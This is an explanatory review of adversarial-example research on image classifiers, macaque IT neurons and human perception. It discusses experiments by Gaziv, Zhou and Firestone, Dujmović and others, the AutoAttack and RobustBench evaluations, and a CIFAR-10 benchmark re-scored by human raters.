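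A companion abstract, Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025), *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, reports that the robust model's alterations strengthened connected outlines, such as face-like curves, while the standard model's mostly changed textures, such as fur. This fits the idea that adversarial training makes a network rely on larger structures. However, the recordings came from regions that respond to faces, where face-like curves were likely to work well anyway.

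The team has since compared more networks. *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium* (2025), a conference abstract, reports that a robust self-attention network also controlled neurons well, so the advantage is not limited to ResNet-50. Reznik and colleagues cite a 2026 preprint by Prince's team for the same finding, that adversarially trained networks control neurons better than non-robust ones. Another abstract, *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, reports from the team's wider evaluation that networks that fail at control tend to change very fine detail, which affects neurons less. Some of these networks can still predict which of another network's pictures will control the neurons. They seem to have learned the features the neurons respond to, but their gradients point in other directions.

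Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological* *neural representations*, asked how sensitive the neurons themselves are. They recorded from 21 sites in IT, each a small cluster of neurons near one electrode, and measured

$$\tilde{s}(\epsilon)=\frac{1}{\sigma}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\big|r(x)-r(x+\delta)\big|\Big]$$

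Here r(x) is the site's response to picture x, and σ is how much that response varies from one picture to another. The formula gives the largest change in response that an attack of size ε can cause, averaged over pictures and divided by σ. The same measure works for a single unit in an artificial network.

Units in a standard ResNet-50 were about ten times as sensitive as the monkey's neurons, while units in two robust networks were slightly less sensitive than the neurons. The comparison favours the neurons, because the researchers attacked the networks with full access and used the best of 100 attempts, but could attack the neurons only through a stand-in.

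After each day's recording, they retrained the stand-in on the neurons' responses to that day's attacks, then used it to compute the next day's attacks. Between the second and the sixth day, the effect of the smallest attacks grew 2.7-fold. The neurons had presumably not become more sensitive, so the earlier stand-in must have missed more than half of the weakness that the later one found. The 2023 experiment with the nine animals did not use people's answers in this way, so its figures may also be too low.

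IT neurons respond more to some categories than to others, but small attacks could also change this. An average budget of about 4 was enough to make a site respond as strongly to a picture from its least preferred category as to one from its most preferred. At a budget of 10, such pictures produced 310 impulses per second on average, compared with 216 for the most preferred category. The altered pictures usually looked nothing like that category.

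The neurons responded to changes with a budget of 1, which is less than turning a single pixel from black to white. Guo and colleagues point out that this is puzzling, because 50 people who compared altered and unaltered pictures at that budget were right 51 percent of the time, hardly better than guessing. Perception could be less robust than people had assumed, or a later stage of processing could correct the errors of individual neurons. The 2023 results with people give some support to each possibility. People's answers were easy to change, but only with budgets well above those that overturn a single site's preference. An attacker can use the whole budget to change one site's response, but recognising a dog surely depends on many sites.

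In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) set out to control the activity of many sites together. They recorded from about ten IT sites at a time in three macaques, fitted a model overnight, and the next day showed the animals pictures altered to produce a chosen pattern of activity. In one test they tried to raise the activity of a single site and leave six others unchanged. For three targets, activity rose by 5.4, 3.8 and 3.5 standard deviations on average, beyond the range that ordinary photographs produce, while the other sites changed little. For patterns spread over ten sites, the intended effect averaged 2.7 standard deviations, about two and a half times the side effects.

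The model predicted larger and cleaner effects than the researchers measured, so it too is an imperfect guide. It also predicted that no single alteration would work on every picture, which means an attacker would have to compute a new one for each. The alterations were nearly invisible on inspection, and the method still worked on quick sequences of views that imitated an eye moving over a scene. The experiment measured the monkeys' neurons but not what they saw, so it can't show that their perception changed.

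### Has the viewer been fooled, or has the picture changed?

Suppose an attack with a budget of 30 alters a photo of a dog, and most people then call it a cat. Either the attack has fooled them, or the photo now shows a cat and they are right.

Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, argue that there are no known adversarial examples for human vision, and list the contrary belief among the myths of their field. They apply a standard from machine learning, which requires that a tiny change to any picture can make the target see any other category chosen in advance. For example, a standard ResNet-50 labels their photograph of bananas as a crocodile after each pixel value is changed by at most 1 percent of its range. Their "crocodile conjecture" is that no change this small will make a person see a crocodile. They argue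 that people rely heavily on shape, and that tiny changes can't alter an object's outline much.

They concede that nobody knows for certain, and they describe an experiment that could prove them wrong. Viewers would look straight at the picture for at least 100 to 200 milliseconds and choose between "banana" and "crocodile". They think the 2018 experiment by Elsayed and colleagues does not qualify because it paired similar categories and used conditions in which people got about a quarter of the pictures wrong anyway.

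Gaziv and colleagues avoided both of these problems. They showed pictures in the centre of the screen for 200 milliseconds and moved people's answers between animals as different as a crab and a primate. But their changes to the pictures were too large. A change of 1 percent in every value amounts to an l2 distance of about 3.9. Their budget of 30 is nearly eight times that, and even with the best guide, changes had little effect below about 9. The experiment therefore doesn't refute the crocodile conjecture, under which none of the pictures behind the 90 percent figure counts as an adversarial example.

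The 1 percent limit is questionable, though, because changes of that size fool a standard network, and any target that is harder to fool will look better by comparison. Reznik and colleagues list four robust classifiers that label 71 to 80 percent of pictures correctly without an attack, and still label 42 to 62 percent correctly under a strong attack with a limit of 4/255, or about 1.6 percent. Standard networks, robust networks and people seem to need increasingly large changes to be fooled. A fixed limit hides this because it shows only whether each target is fooled by changes of up to that size.

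The argument that the attack fooled people is that it changed the pictures only slightly compared with the distance between different photographs. A photograph of a dog altered by a distance of 30 is still much closer to the original than to a typical photograph of a cat. Gaziv and colleagues add that random changes of up to 30 do not impair people's recognition, so one would expect every picture within that distance to look like the same animal.

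A sceptic could answer that the random changes deserve little weight because they mostly cancel. Painting out an animal's eyes may also be a smaller change than adding harmless noise, yet it clearly alters the content of the picture. Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, objects more generally to measuring similarity this way. Rotating a picture slightly produces a large distance although people hardly notice it, while removing a few important edges produces a small distance and can change what people see.

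Guo and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the 2023 experiment, had noted that budgets above about 20 are enough to fool people by pasting in another object, without using a model of vision to guide the attack. Squared distances add up over the picture, so replacing a fraction p of it with part of an unrelated photograph changes it by a distance of roughly 130√p. A budget of 30 therefore covers about 5 percent of the picture, or a square of 52 by 52 pixels. A small cat would fit in that space, but many viewers would presumably still say that "dog" best describes the whole picture. The attacks computed on robust networks seem to reshape the animal already in the picture, which uses the budget more efficiently and is also a reason to think that the picture itself has changed.

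The altered animal images resemble adversarial examples more than visual illusions in two ways. Wichmann and Geirhos reject the comparison between adversarial examples and illusions because an illusion depends on a particular arrangement of lines or a particular viewpoint, whereas an attacker can start from any picture. The altered animal images started as arbitrary photographs. Borji adds that illusions take skill and effort to make, while a single gradient step is often enough to fool a network. One graphics processor produced a hundred of the animal images in under five minutes.

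In another respect, illusions are a clearer case of error than altered photographs. A person who sees two equal lines as unequal can discover the mistake by measuring them, but an altered photograph has nothing comparable to measure. If a viewer says "cat", the only evidence that they are wrong is that the picture showed a dog before it was altered.

How many of the 90 percent are errors therefore depends on the definition. Gaziv and colleagues take the original photograph's label as the right answer, so they count all of them. By this measure, an attack on people works about as well as one on a robust network if the attacker has twice the budget. Borji defines an adversarial example as an altered input whose true category, as judged by experts, has stayed the same. Under that definition, an answer is an error only if a careful viewer would still call the picture by its original name. Nobody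 counted these errors, but they may be few. Viewing times of up to 800 milliseconds made little difference, so even careful viewers would probably not have called most of the pictures by their original names.

For budgets as large as 30, I think someone who cares about mistakes could fairly conclude that this second reading is closer to the truth. The result would still be surprising as a finding about vision, because hardly anyone expected that changing so little of a photograph would make it look like a different animal, or that a classifier could identify which part to change. The reading applies equally to the robust network, which is also right to call the picture a cat if it now shows one.

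Both sides would have to accept that a person has made a mistake if a picture fools them while everybody else still sees what it shows. Reznik and colleagues credit the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte with suggesting in 2015 that biological visual systems may have individual weaknesses of this sort. The 2023 experiment could not have detected them because it pooled its participants' answers.

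The experiment did not test warnings, but the two descriptions also lead to different expectations about them. If the attack fools viewers, a warned viewer might look for what is left of the dog and recover the right answer. If the picture really does now show a cat, a warned viewer who answers "dog" is guessing what the original picture showed rather than seeing this one more accurately.

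## People who know that an image was made to fool a machine

In the experiments described so far, nobody told participants that the pictures were attacks. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) told participants something close to that. They described "a machine that can look at a picture and tell us what it is", and said that it sometimes gives surprising answers and had done so for every picture in the experiment. Participants had to guess the machine's answer.

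Other teams had made the pictures to attack image classifiers and had not considered human vision. The eight experiments involved 1,800 people from Mechanical Turk, with a separate group for each.

### Five sets of pictures

Two of the sets contain "fooling images", patterns that show nothing in particular but a network confidently labels as a familiar object. An evolutionary algorithm makes them by varying pictures at random and keeping the variants that raise the network's confidence. One set has 48 regular patterns, such as the crossing red lines that AlexNet, an early and influential network, labelled "baseball". The other has eight pictures that look like coloured television static. A fooling image has no original category, so a person has no correct answer to give.

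The other three sets start from recognisable things. One has 100 handwritten digits with up to 14 percent of their pixels changed. Another has 22 photographs with a patch of noise in one corner. The patch covers about 2 percent of the pixels, which was enough to make a network label a daisy as a jaguar. The last set has 106 computer-rendered objects, including an orange whose surface texture made a network call it a power drill from several angles.

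Participants usually saw one picture and chose among labels. For the static pictures, Zhou and Firestone reversed the task by showing participants a label with five ordinary photographs of the thing it named and asking them to pick the static picture that matched it best. For the digits, they left the original digit off the list of labels, so a person looking at an altered 4 could not answer "4". In Experiment 3b, they didn't mention a machine and just asked "What is this?"

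### Counting people and counting answers

Zhou and Firestone mainly reported the share of participants who matched the machine more often than chance, which ranged from 81 to 98 percent. With 48 pictures and 48 labels, a guesser gets one match on average, so a participant could beat chance with two matches while disagreeing with the machine on the other 46 pictures. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, calculated that blindfolded participants would score 45 percent on this measure, which counts half of the people with exactly one match as beating chance. None of the 335 people who chose among 48 labels matched the machine on as many as 24 pictures.

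Dujmović and colleagues therefore re-analysed the data and reported the average share of answers that matched. That share still depends on the number of options, because someone guessing between two labels is right half the time. A standard correction assumes that people know the machine's answer on a share k of the trials and guess evenly among n options on the rest. The agreement A is then

$$A = k + \frac{1-k}{n}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad k = \frac{A - 1/n}{1 - 1/n}$$

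The last column of the table applies this correction to the averages.

| Experiment | Pictures | Options | People above chance | Average agreement (chance) | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 patterns | The machine's label and a random one | 98% | 74.2% (50%) | 48% |
| 2 | The same 48 | The machine's first and second choices | 91% | 61.6% (50%) | 23% |
| 3a | The same 48 | All 48 labels | 88% | 10.1% (2.1%) | 8% |
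| 3b | The same 48 | All 48 labels, with the question "What is this?" | 90% | 10.0% (2.1%) | 8% |
| 4 | 8 static pictures | All eight pictures, for a given label | 81% | 29.0% (12.5%) | 19% |
| 5 | 100 altered digits | The nine other digits | 89% | 16.0% (11.1%) | 6% |
| 6 | 22 photographs | The machine's label and a random one | 87% | 73.5% (50%) | 47% |
| 7 | 106 rendered objects | The machine's label and a random one | 83% | 59.6% (50%) | 19% |

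The first four rows all use the same pictures, but k falls from 48 to 8 percent as the options change. If people either knew the machine's answer or had no idea, k would be about the same in all four rows, so they must often have known just enough to reject a random label.

The agreement is still well above chance. When people chose among all 48 labels, their most popular answer matched the machine's label for 12 of the 48 pictures, while guessing would produce about one match. Zhou and Firestone also note that the machine's label was among the five most popular answers for 63 percent of the pictures, compared with about 10 percent by chance. But Dujmović and colleagues found that agreement was no better than chance for 21 of the 48, and that some of the successes were hardly attacks. For example, a pattern that AlexNet labelled "chainlink fence" looks like a chainlink fence, so the label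 was arguably correct.

A blogger re-analysed the same data in *An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019* and got nearly the same averages (60.6 percent for Experiment 2 and 58.9 percent for Experiment 7). Those averages are sound. The blogger also counted how many people did significantly better than chance. These figures, such as 8.4 percent for the static pictures, are much lower than the published ones, but they are less informative because each person made only eight choices about those pictures. The post describes 95 percent confidence intervals, but its code uses 99 percent for Experiments 4 to 7, so a person needed at least five matches out of eight to be counted.

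The blogger's most useful finding is that people answered "8" far more often than any other digit, perhaps because extra bright pixels tend to close the loops of other numerals. The blogger goes a little too far in concluding that most people did not agree with the machine and simply called everything an 8. Someone who always answers "8" matches the machine only on images it also classified as 8, so agreement would be roughly at chance if the machine's answers were evenly spread. Average agreement was 16 percent, which suggests that people picked up a little more than that.

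### How the wrong options create agreement

Dujmović and colleagues tested the effect of the options. They took ten of the 48 patterns and asked 200 people to choose among four labels for each. Half of the participants saw three wrong labels drawn at random from the original list. For the other half, the researchers picked wrong labels for objects that shared some visible feature with the pattern. For example, one pattern contains a fluorescent orange curve, and the network labelled it "volcano". The wrong options were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", any of which might contain an orange curve. Participants agreed with the network 49.8 percent of the time with random options and 28.5 percent of the time with similar ones, compared with 25 percent expected by chance.

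A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that participants can make out a feature such as the orange curve in a third of the pictures and nothing useful in the others. They have no idea which orange thing the machine had in mind. If the wrong options are "penguin", "baseball" and "bagel", only "volcano" fits the curve, and they choose it every time. If the wrong options all fit the curve as well, they are right a quarter of the time. On pictures where they see nothing, they are right a quarter of the time in either case. The expected agreement is

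$$\text{random options: } \tfrac13(100\%) + \tfrac23(25\%) = 50\%$$
$$\text{similar options: } \tfrac13(25\%) + \tfrac23(25\%) = 25\%$$

These invented participants can't tell a volcano from a table lamp in any of the pictures, yet they agree with the machine twice as often as chance when the options are random. Their results are close to those of Dujmović and colleagues. To produce the extra 3.5 points in the real experiment, participants would have to recognise the machine's label outright about one time in twenty.

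The choice of options can also make agreement look lower than it is. The researchers chose the similar labels by their own judgement, and if those labels fit the picture better than the machine's label does, people will do worse than chance. This happened in a later experiment with other pictures. So neither 28.5 percent nor 49.8 percent is the "true" level of agreement. The comparison with the network is still informative. The network could choose from all 1,000 of its labels, including "lighter" and "table lamp", and it chose "volcano" with more than 99 percent confidence, while people could narrow the pattern down to a group of things but rarely to one.

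Zhou and Firestone had anticipated this problem, so they used the machine's second choice as the wrong option in Experiment 2. For the round golden pattern labelled "bagel", the second choice was "pretzel". Dujmović and colleagues reply that a network with 99 percent confidence in its first choice has almost none left for its second, so the second choice may not be the label that people would find hardest to reject.

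It would also help to let people say that they see nothing. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) includes a "cannot tell" button in a test of the opposite kind of attack, where the picture turns into colour noise and the network still labels it correctly. The button separates some guesses from recognition, although only five people have taken the test so far.

### Which pictures and which attacks

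For each category, the evolutionary algorithm had produced several pictures that the network labelled with high confidence. Dujmović and colleagues asked 100 people which of five pictures looked most and least like the category, then showed those two pictures to new participants, who chose between the network's label and random wrong ones. Participants chose the network's label far more often than chance for the best pictures and less often than chance for the worst. If the network classified penguins much as people do, we would expect its other penguin pictures to look at least somewhat like penguins to people.

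How often people match the machine's label depends on the method of attack as well as the picture. With ten labels to choose from, people matched the machine about 26 percent of the time on fooling images made for networks trained on photographs. On images made for networks trained on handwritten digits, they were at or barely above chance. The researchers then made their own static by starting from random pixels and following the gradient until a network was more than 99 percent confident. People saw three of these pictures and had to pick the one that contained a given object. They did no better than chance overall, and they did not reliably beat chance on any single picture. The eight static pictures in the 2019 experiment looked similar, but Zhou and Firestone mention that many of them have a small object near the centre that a viewer can find on close inspection.

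People did not reliably agree with attacks even when many networks did. Dujmović and colleagues chose 20 pictures to which at least nine of ten networks gave the same label with high confidence. People's agreement with the networks was well above chance when the answer options were random, but slightly below chance when the options were similar. These networks all had standard training, so the result fits with the weak effect of standard networks' attacks on people in the experiments by Gaziv and colleagues.

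Zhou and Firestone excluded the least visible attacks, such as the one that makes a network label a panda as a gibbon. They doubted that anyone could see a gibbon in that image, but thought the reason might be the limited resolution of human eyes and screens, in which case the failure would reveal little about how people recognise objects. Dujmović and colleagues don't think eyesight explains much. The same algorithm produced some patterns that people could decipher and others they could not, and it seems unlikely that it relied on invisible detail only for the second kind. Networks also fail when an attacker makes changes that anyone can see, such as to an object's colour or pose.

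### Guessing a machine's answer and resisting an attack

The digits show most clearly how recognising an image differs from guessing a machine's answer. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) first made this kind of altered digit to attack a network, in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*. They asked people whether each picture showed a digit and, if so, which one. In their last experiment, 203 people recognised 96 percent of the pictures as digits and named 95 percent correctly, so the attack had not fooled them. The people who later guessed the machine's answer to such digits presumably also recognised the original digits. They gave a different answer because Zhou and Firestone asked for the machine's answer and had removed the obvious one from the list.

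Zhou and Firestone compare this with seeing a dog in a cloud. A person can say that the cloud looks like a dog without believing that it is one, whereas a classifier has to give its best label and can't make that distinction. Zhou and Firestone also doubt that participants would have recognised most of the pictures without a list of possible labels.

For the 48 patterns, knowing that a machine had produced surprising answers made almost no difference to how often people matched those answers. People who tried to guess the machine's answer matched it on 10.1 percent of the patterns, compared with 10.0 percent for people who heard nothing about a machine and said what they saw. The patterns weren't pictures of anything else that the first group had to ignore, so both groups may have picked the label that looked best to them.

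People who can spot what misled a machine may still be unable to resist an attack on their own perception, because the two tasks are nearly opposite. A viewer of an altered digit sees the original digit and has to look for what misled the machine. In the strongest animal pictures by Gaziv and colleagues, the viewer sees the attacker's chosen category and would have to work out what the picture showed before it was altered.

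There is some evidence that adversarial perturbations, the changes made to a picture to fool a machine, contain clues to the original. In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023), groups of twelve people saw only the perturbations and could often name the object in the original picture, because the perturbations contained features that closely resembled it. But someone facing an actual attack sees only the altered picture and can't easily separate the perturbation from the original.

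People can also notice that someone has tampered with a picture, which is a weaker form of protection. In *SCOOTER* (2025), Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues had 346 people rate whether pictures looked modified. The pictures came from six attacks that try to fool classifiers by recolouring or redrawing parts of a photograph, with no limit on how much each pixel can change. None of the six went unnoticed, but the task told everyone to look for modifications. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), participants saw a heavily altered example before judging 50 pictures. Neither experiment had an uninformed group for comparison, so the effect of the instructions is unknown. Noticing an alteration also doesn't tell a viewer what the picture showed before.

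### Experiments on warning and training

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to receive a warning or training before they saw alterations computed to mislead human vision. Veerabadran and colleagues found a slight bias even when viewing time was unlimited, but they did not vary what participants knew.

The closest experiment on training with such alterations, *L-WISE* (2024), used a robust classifier to make pictures easier to recognise while novices learned new visual categories. It started with easier pictures and reduced the enhancement as training went on. People trained this way finished sooner and were more accurate on ordinary pictures afterwards. Robust classifiers can therefore find changes that help people learn as well as changes that mislead them, but the experiment did not test whether the training made anyone harder to fool.

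Zhou and Firestone thought that practice might help people decipher attacks, because agreement on the static pictures rose from about 23 percent on the first choice to 35 percent on the eighth. The blogger's simpler explanation is that participants could rule out pictures they had already matched with a label, because the same eight pictures were available for every choice. Ruling pictures out helps only if the earlier matches were right more often than chance. The rise may reflect this elimination rather than a skill that would carry over to new pictures.

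Experiments with fake videos and faces have used random assignment. They are only a rough guide to adversarial attacks, because people who make such fakes aim for realism and do not compute changes to shift a viewer's answer. Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, showed about 1,080 people in Britain five clips of the actor Tom Cruise. Without a warning, 32.9 percent of those whose set included a fake noticed something out of the ordinary, compared with 34.1 percent of those who saw only real clips. A third group was warned that at least one clip was fake, then saw the set with the fake. Just 21.6 percent of this group picked only the fake, and nearly half picked more than one clip.

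The 21.6 percent figure understates how well the warned group did. Slightly more than half of them picked a single clip as the fake, and about two in five of these people were right, compared with the one in five expected by chance. The experiment doesn't show how much the warning helped, because the researchers asked the warned group which clips were fake but asked the others only whether anything seemed odd. The warned group often called real clips fake, which suggests that the warning made people more suspicious, and perhaps also more observant.

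Rehman, Meier and colleagues (2025), in *Training humans for synthetic face image detection*, tested whether training helps people spot synthetic faces. Each of 184 participants judged 16 faces, half of them synthetic, before a break and 16 after it. During the break, one randomly chosen group learned to examine a face region by region and look for flaws such as mismatched earrings or glasses that merge into the skin, while the other group rested. The trained group generally did better than the control group, though the researchers describe the benefit as moderate. Trained participants caught more synthetic faces but also called more real faces synthetic, so part of the change was a greater tendency to call any face synthetic.

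*Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* describes training that also pointed out flaws and gave feedback after each answer. Trained people did significantly better, whether or not they had an exceptional memory for faces. But the researchers recruited the trained groups separately instead of assigning people at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

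This kind of training teaches people to spot the mistakes that current image generators make, and Rehman and colleagues expect to need new guidelines as the generators improve. Training people to spot optimised alterations would be even harder to keep up to date, because an attacker who learned what people had practised on could search for alterations they hadn't practised on.

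## A robustness benchmark re-scored by people

Robust classifiers are usually scored by the percentage of attacked pictures they still label correctly, meaning with the original photograph's label. This is fair only if the original subject stays recognisable, so benchmarks limit how much an attack can change the picture. On CIFAR-10 the usual limit is 8 of the 255 brightness levels per pixel value. The best networks label nearly all of the unattacked CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, but in early 2024 the record under attack was only about 71 percent. Bartoldson and colleagues investigated whether bigger networks and more training data would close this gap. They also checked whether people could still label the attacked pictures "correctly".

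### AutoAttack and RobustBench

A network's score under attack depends on how good the search for attacks was. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) describes one way the search can fail. When a network is almost certain of the right category, the gradient of the usual loss can be so small that the computer rounds it to zero. PGD then has no direction to move in, and the network appears robust. Dividing all the network's category scores by a constant changes none of its answers but restores the gradient and exposes the weakness.

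Croce and Hein's solution is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two of them are versions of PGD that start with large steps, halve the step size when progress stalls, and then resume from the best picture found so far. One of the two also replaces the usual loss with a ratio, which in its untargeted form is

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{s_{\text{best wrong}} - s_{\text{correct}}}{s_{\text{highest}} - s_{\text{third}}}$$

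Each s is one of the network's category scores. The numerator compares the highest-scoring wrong category with the correct one, and the denominator is the gap between the highest and third-highest scores overall. Multiplying every score by a constant scales both equally, so it changes the network's confidence but not the loss. AutoAttack uses a targeted version of this loss, aimed at nine wrong categories in turn. The third attack looks for the nearest picture that the network gets wrong, and the fourth uses 5,000 rounds of trial and error instead of gradients. A picture counts towards the network's score only if the network withstands all four attacks on it.

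Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, accuracy was lower than the papers had reported, and for 13 classifiers it was more than 10 points lower. They recommend AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists AutoAttack scores and ranks networks by the lowest accuracy to which any known attack has reduced them. A standard network on its CIFAR-10 list scores 94.78 percent without an attack and 0.0 percent with one. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained scores 44.04 percent under attack.

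### A predicted plateau

Bartoldson and colleagues carried out 238 training runs, with networks of different sizes and with different amounts of synthetic pictures made to resemble CIFAR-10. They then fitted a formula for the loss under attack, of a kind that researchers also use for language models:

$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training pictures. The first two terms shrink as N and D grow, and E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and training set. The fitted values for perfectly realistic synthetic pictures were A = 6.69, α = 0.24, B = 9.89, β = 0.23 and E = 0.48. A straight line fitted to the training runs converts loss into accuracy:

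$$\text{accuracy} = 1.2575 - 0.7496\,L, \qquad 1.2575 - 0.7496\times 0.48 \approx 0.90$$

So the formula predicts that accuracy levels off near 90 percent. Less realistic pictures lower this limit. With one of the researchers' best generators, E is 0.56 and the limit falls to about 84 percent.

They used the formula to choose better combinations of network size and training data, and set a new record of 73.71 percent with a network of 366 million parameters. That took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. They estimate that reaching 90 percent would take about 10³⁰ operations, which would keep 25,000 of the fastest chips then available running for some 3,000 years.

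An extrapolation over nine orders of magnitude is not very precise. A second formula, which the team fitted to more of its training runs, has E = 0.52 and would put the limit at about 87 percent. The conversion line also comes from a PGD attack, which tends to leave accuracy about one percentage point higher than AutoAttack does. The evidence for some limit below 100 percent is stronger than the evidence for a limit of 90 percent in particular.

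### Three researchers and GPT-4

The record network mislabelled 2,629 of the 10,000 test pictures under attack. Three members of the research team labelled the attacked versions of those pictures, choosing among the ten CIFAR-10 categories and marking their confidence as low or higher. They worked at their own pace over several days. After each attacked picture, they labelled its clean original. GPT-4, an OpenAI model that can process images, served as a fourth rater for the attacked versions.

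The people were right on about 1,675 of the attacked pictures on average, or 64 percent. To get a score for the whole benchmark, Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would also have been right on all 7,371 pictures that the network got right:

$$\frac{7{,}371+1{,}675}{10{,}000}\approx 90.46\%$$

GPT-4 labelled 1,160 of the attacked pictures correctly, which gives it 85.31 percent by the same method.

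The raters were familiar with CIFAR-10, knew which pictures were attacks, and had a running count of their correct answers on the web page, but they still missed more than a third of the attacked pictures. Nobody without these advantages labelled the same pictures, so it is unclear how much the advantages helped. The team did test a warning on GPT-4, and its performance on a subset improved by about 5 percent when the instructions explained that some pictures might have been attacked and how this could affect the objects in them.

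The raters would have made some of their mistakes without the attack. CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 pixels wide and can be hard to make out, and the network had missed 632 of the 2,629 without any attack. The raters did about 25 percentage points better on the clean versions, so they missed roughly 300 of them. On average they missed 954 of the attacked pictures, so perhaps a third of the gap between 90 and 100 percent would have existed without the attack.

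### Deceptive and ambiguous pictures

Bartoldson and colleagues then separated the pictures that were difficult from those that no longer showed what the label said. They counted a picture as valid if two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one gave it with high confidence. Under this rule, which was meant to discount lucky guesses, 1,902 of the pictures were valid and 727 were invalid.

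Of the invalid pictures, 39 percent are classed as deceptive, meaning that the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. In some examples, a cat has become a bird or a horse has become a dog. The rest are classed as ambiguous. They show no clear object, and people described them as warped. The clean originals were much easier to recognise.

Removing the 727 invalid pictures leaves 9,273 and changes the scores as follows:

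| | All 10,000 pictures | Without the 727 invalid ones |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 7,371 right, 73.71% | 7,371 right, 79.49% |
| Average person, credited with the network's 7,371 | about 9,046 right, 90.46% | about 8,945 right, 96.46% |

Both scores had to rise because the researchers looked for invalid pictures only among those the network had missed, and used the raters' own failures to identify them. The increase to 96.46 percent is therefore not independent evidence that people do well on valid pictures.

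The second column implies that people made about 328 of their 954 mistakes on pictures that counted as valid. Invalid pictures therefore account for about two thirds of the human error of about 10 percent, although Bartoldson and colleagues attribute all of it to such pictures.

### What the 90 percent measures

The attack was computed on the network, so the network faced a white-box attack while the people faced a transfer attack, which is usually much weaker. For this reason, the researchers warn in a footnote against concluding that people are 90 percent robust and the best network 74 percent. An attack computed on a closer model of human vision would presumably lower the human score too, though nobody knows by how much.

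Another problem is that no person labelled the 7,371 pictures that the network got right. People would surely have missed a few. If they had missed 2 percent of these, their score would be 89.0 percent instead of 90.46. Bartoldson and colleagues therefore describe their human scores as upper bounds.

The three raters were also on the team making the argument, so they may have been readier than outsiders to see a picture as damaged, or better at recognising poor ones. All three scored at least 21 points worse on attacked pictures than on clean ones, so the drop does not depend on one careless rater. But three people are too few to show how much viewers in general would differ.

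The close match between the human score and the predicted plateau is less impressive for similar reasons. The human score comes from attacks on a network that is 74 percent accurate, while the plateau is a prediction for a hypothetical network of unlimited size. Attacks on more robust networks tend to change more of what people see, so attacks on the hypothetical network might make more than 727 pictures invalid. The two numbers could easily have differed by several points, because an alternative formula gives 87 percent and the human score depends on an untested assumption.

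The 90 percent figure is more useful as a rough estimate of how often the original label still fits after this attack on this network. That estimate depends on which network the attacker started from, but not on whether people could withstand an attack designed to fool them. Gaziv and colleagues found that attacks computed on a standard network barely changed people's answers, so after such attacks most labels probably still fit. A benchmark organiser therefore can't delete the same 727 pictures for every network on a leaderboard. People would have to label the attacked pictures again for each network.

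### When ignoring a change is the mistake

A network's wrong answer can also be counted as correct. This happens when an attack turns a horse into what everybody sees as a dog and the network still answers "horse". In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) study such pictures and call them invariance-based adversarial examples, because the network's answer stays the same when it should change. The more familiar sensitivity-based examples make a network change an answer that is still correct.

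Their argument starts from the smallest change that gives a picture x a new category in people's eyes:

$$\varepsilon^*(x)=\min\{\|\delta\| : \mathcal{O}(x+\delta)\notin\{y,\bot\}\}$$

O is the label that people give, y is the original label, and ⊥ stands for a picture that people can't label. Suppose an engineer trains a network to ignore every change up to a budget ε. If ε is larger than ε*(x), the network will keep its old answer on some pictures that now show something else. If ε is smaller, a larger change that means nothing to people may still fool the network. No choice of ε prevents both errors, because two changes of the same size in pixels can alter the content by very different amounts. Tramèr and colleagues prove that a distance measure that always agreed with people would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier, because it could be used to label a new picture by finding the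 nearest picture with a known label.

The researchers tested this on handwritten digits. For each of 100 images, a program found the most similar image of a different digit, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and used it to alter the original. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people labelled samples of the altered digits mixed with ordinary ones. When pixels could change by up to 40 percent of the full brightness range, or 102 levels, at least 70 percent of the raters agreed on a new label for 37 percent of the automatic examples and 88 percent of the handmade ones.

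The researchers ran these digits through a network with a certified defence, which had been proved to label at least 87 percent of the test digits correctly under any attack within the 0.4 budget. On the automatic examples, its labels matched the original labels 96 percent of the time but matched people's labels only 63 percent of the time (the paper's introduction gives 60). On the handmade examples, they matched people's labels 12 percent of the time, which is about chance. The proof is valid, but it guarantees agreement with the original labels, which were often no longer right for the altered digits.

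Adversarial training made this failure more common. Tramèr and colleagues tested networks on digits that people had relabelled after a change of at most 0.3. An undefended network agreed with the new labels for 33 percent of the digits, while a network trained on PGD attacks of that size agreed with none. The sample was at most a few dozen digits, but networks trained with larger attack budgets also agreed with people less.

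These budgets are much larger than 8 levels, and a digit is much simpler than a photograph. Tramèr and colleagues thought that the trade-off would also apply to natural pictures, but was not yet visible because networks were not robust enough. They cite earlier work in which changes of 25 levels reliably fooled people who labelled CIFAR-10 pictures. Changes of only 8 levels were enough for the deceptive pictures of 2024, which were made using a far more robust network to guide the attack.

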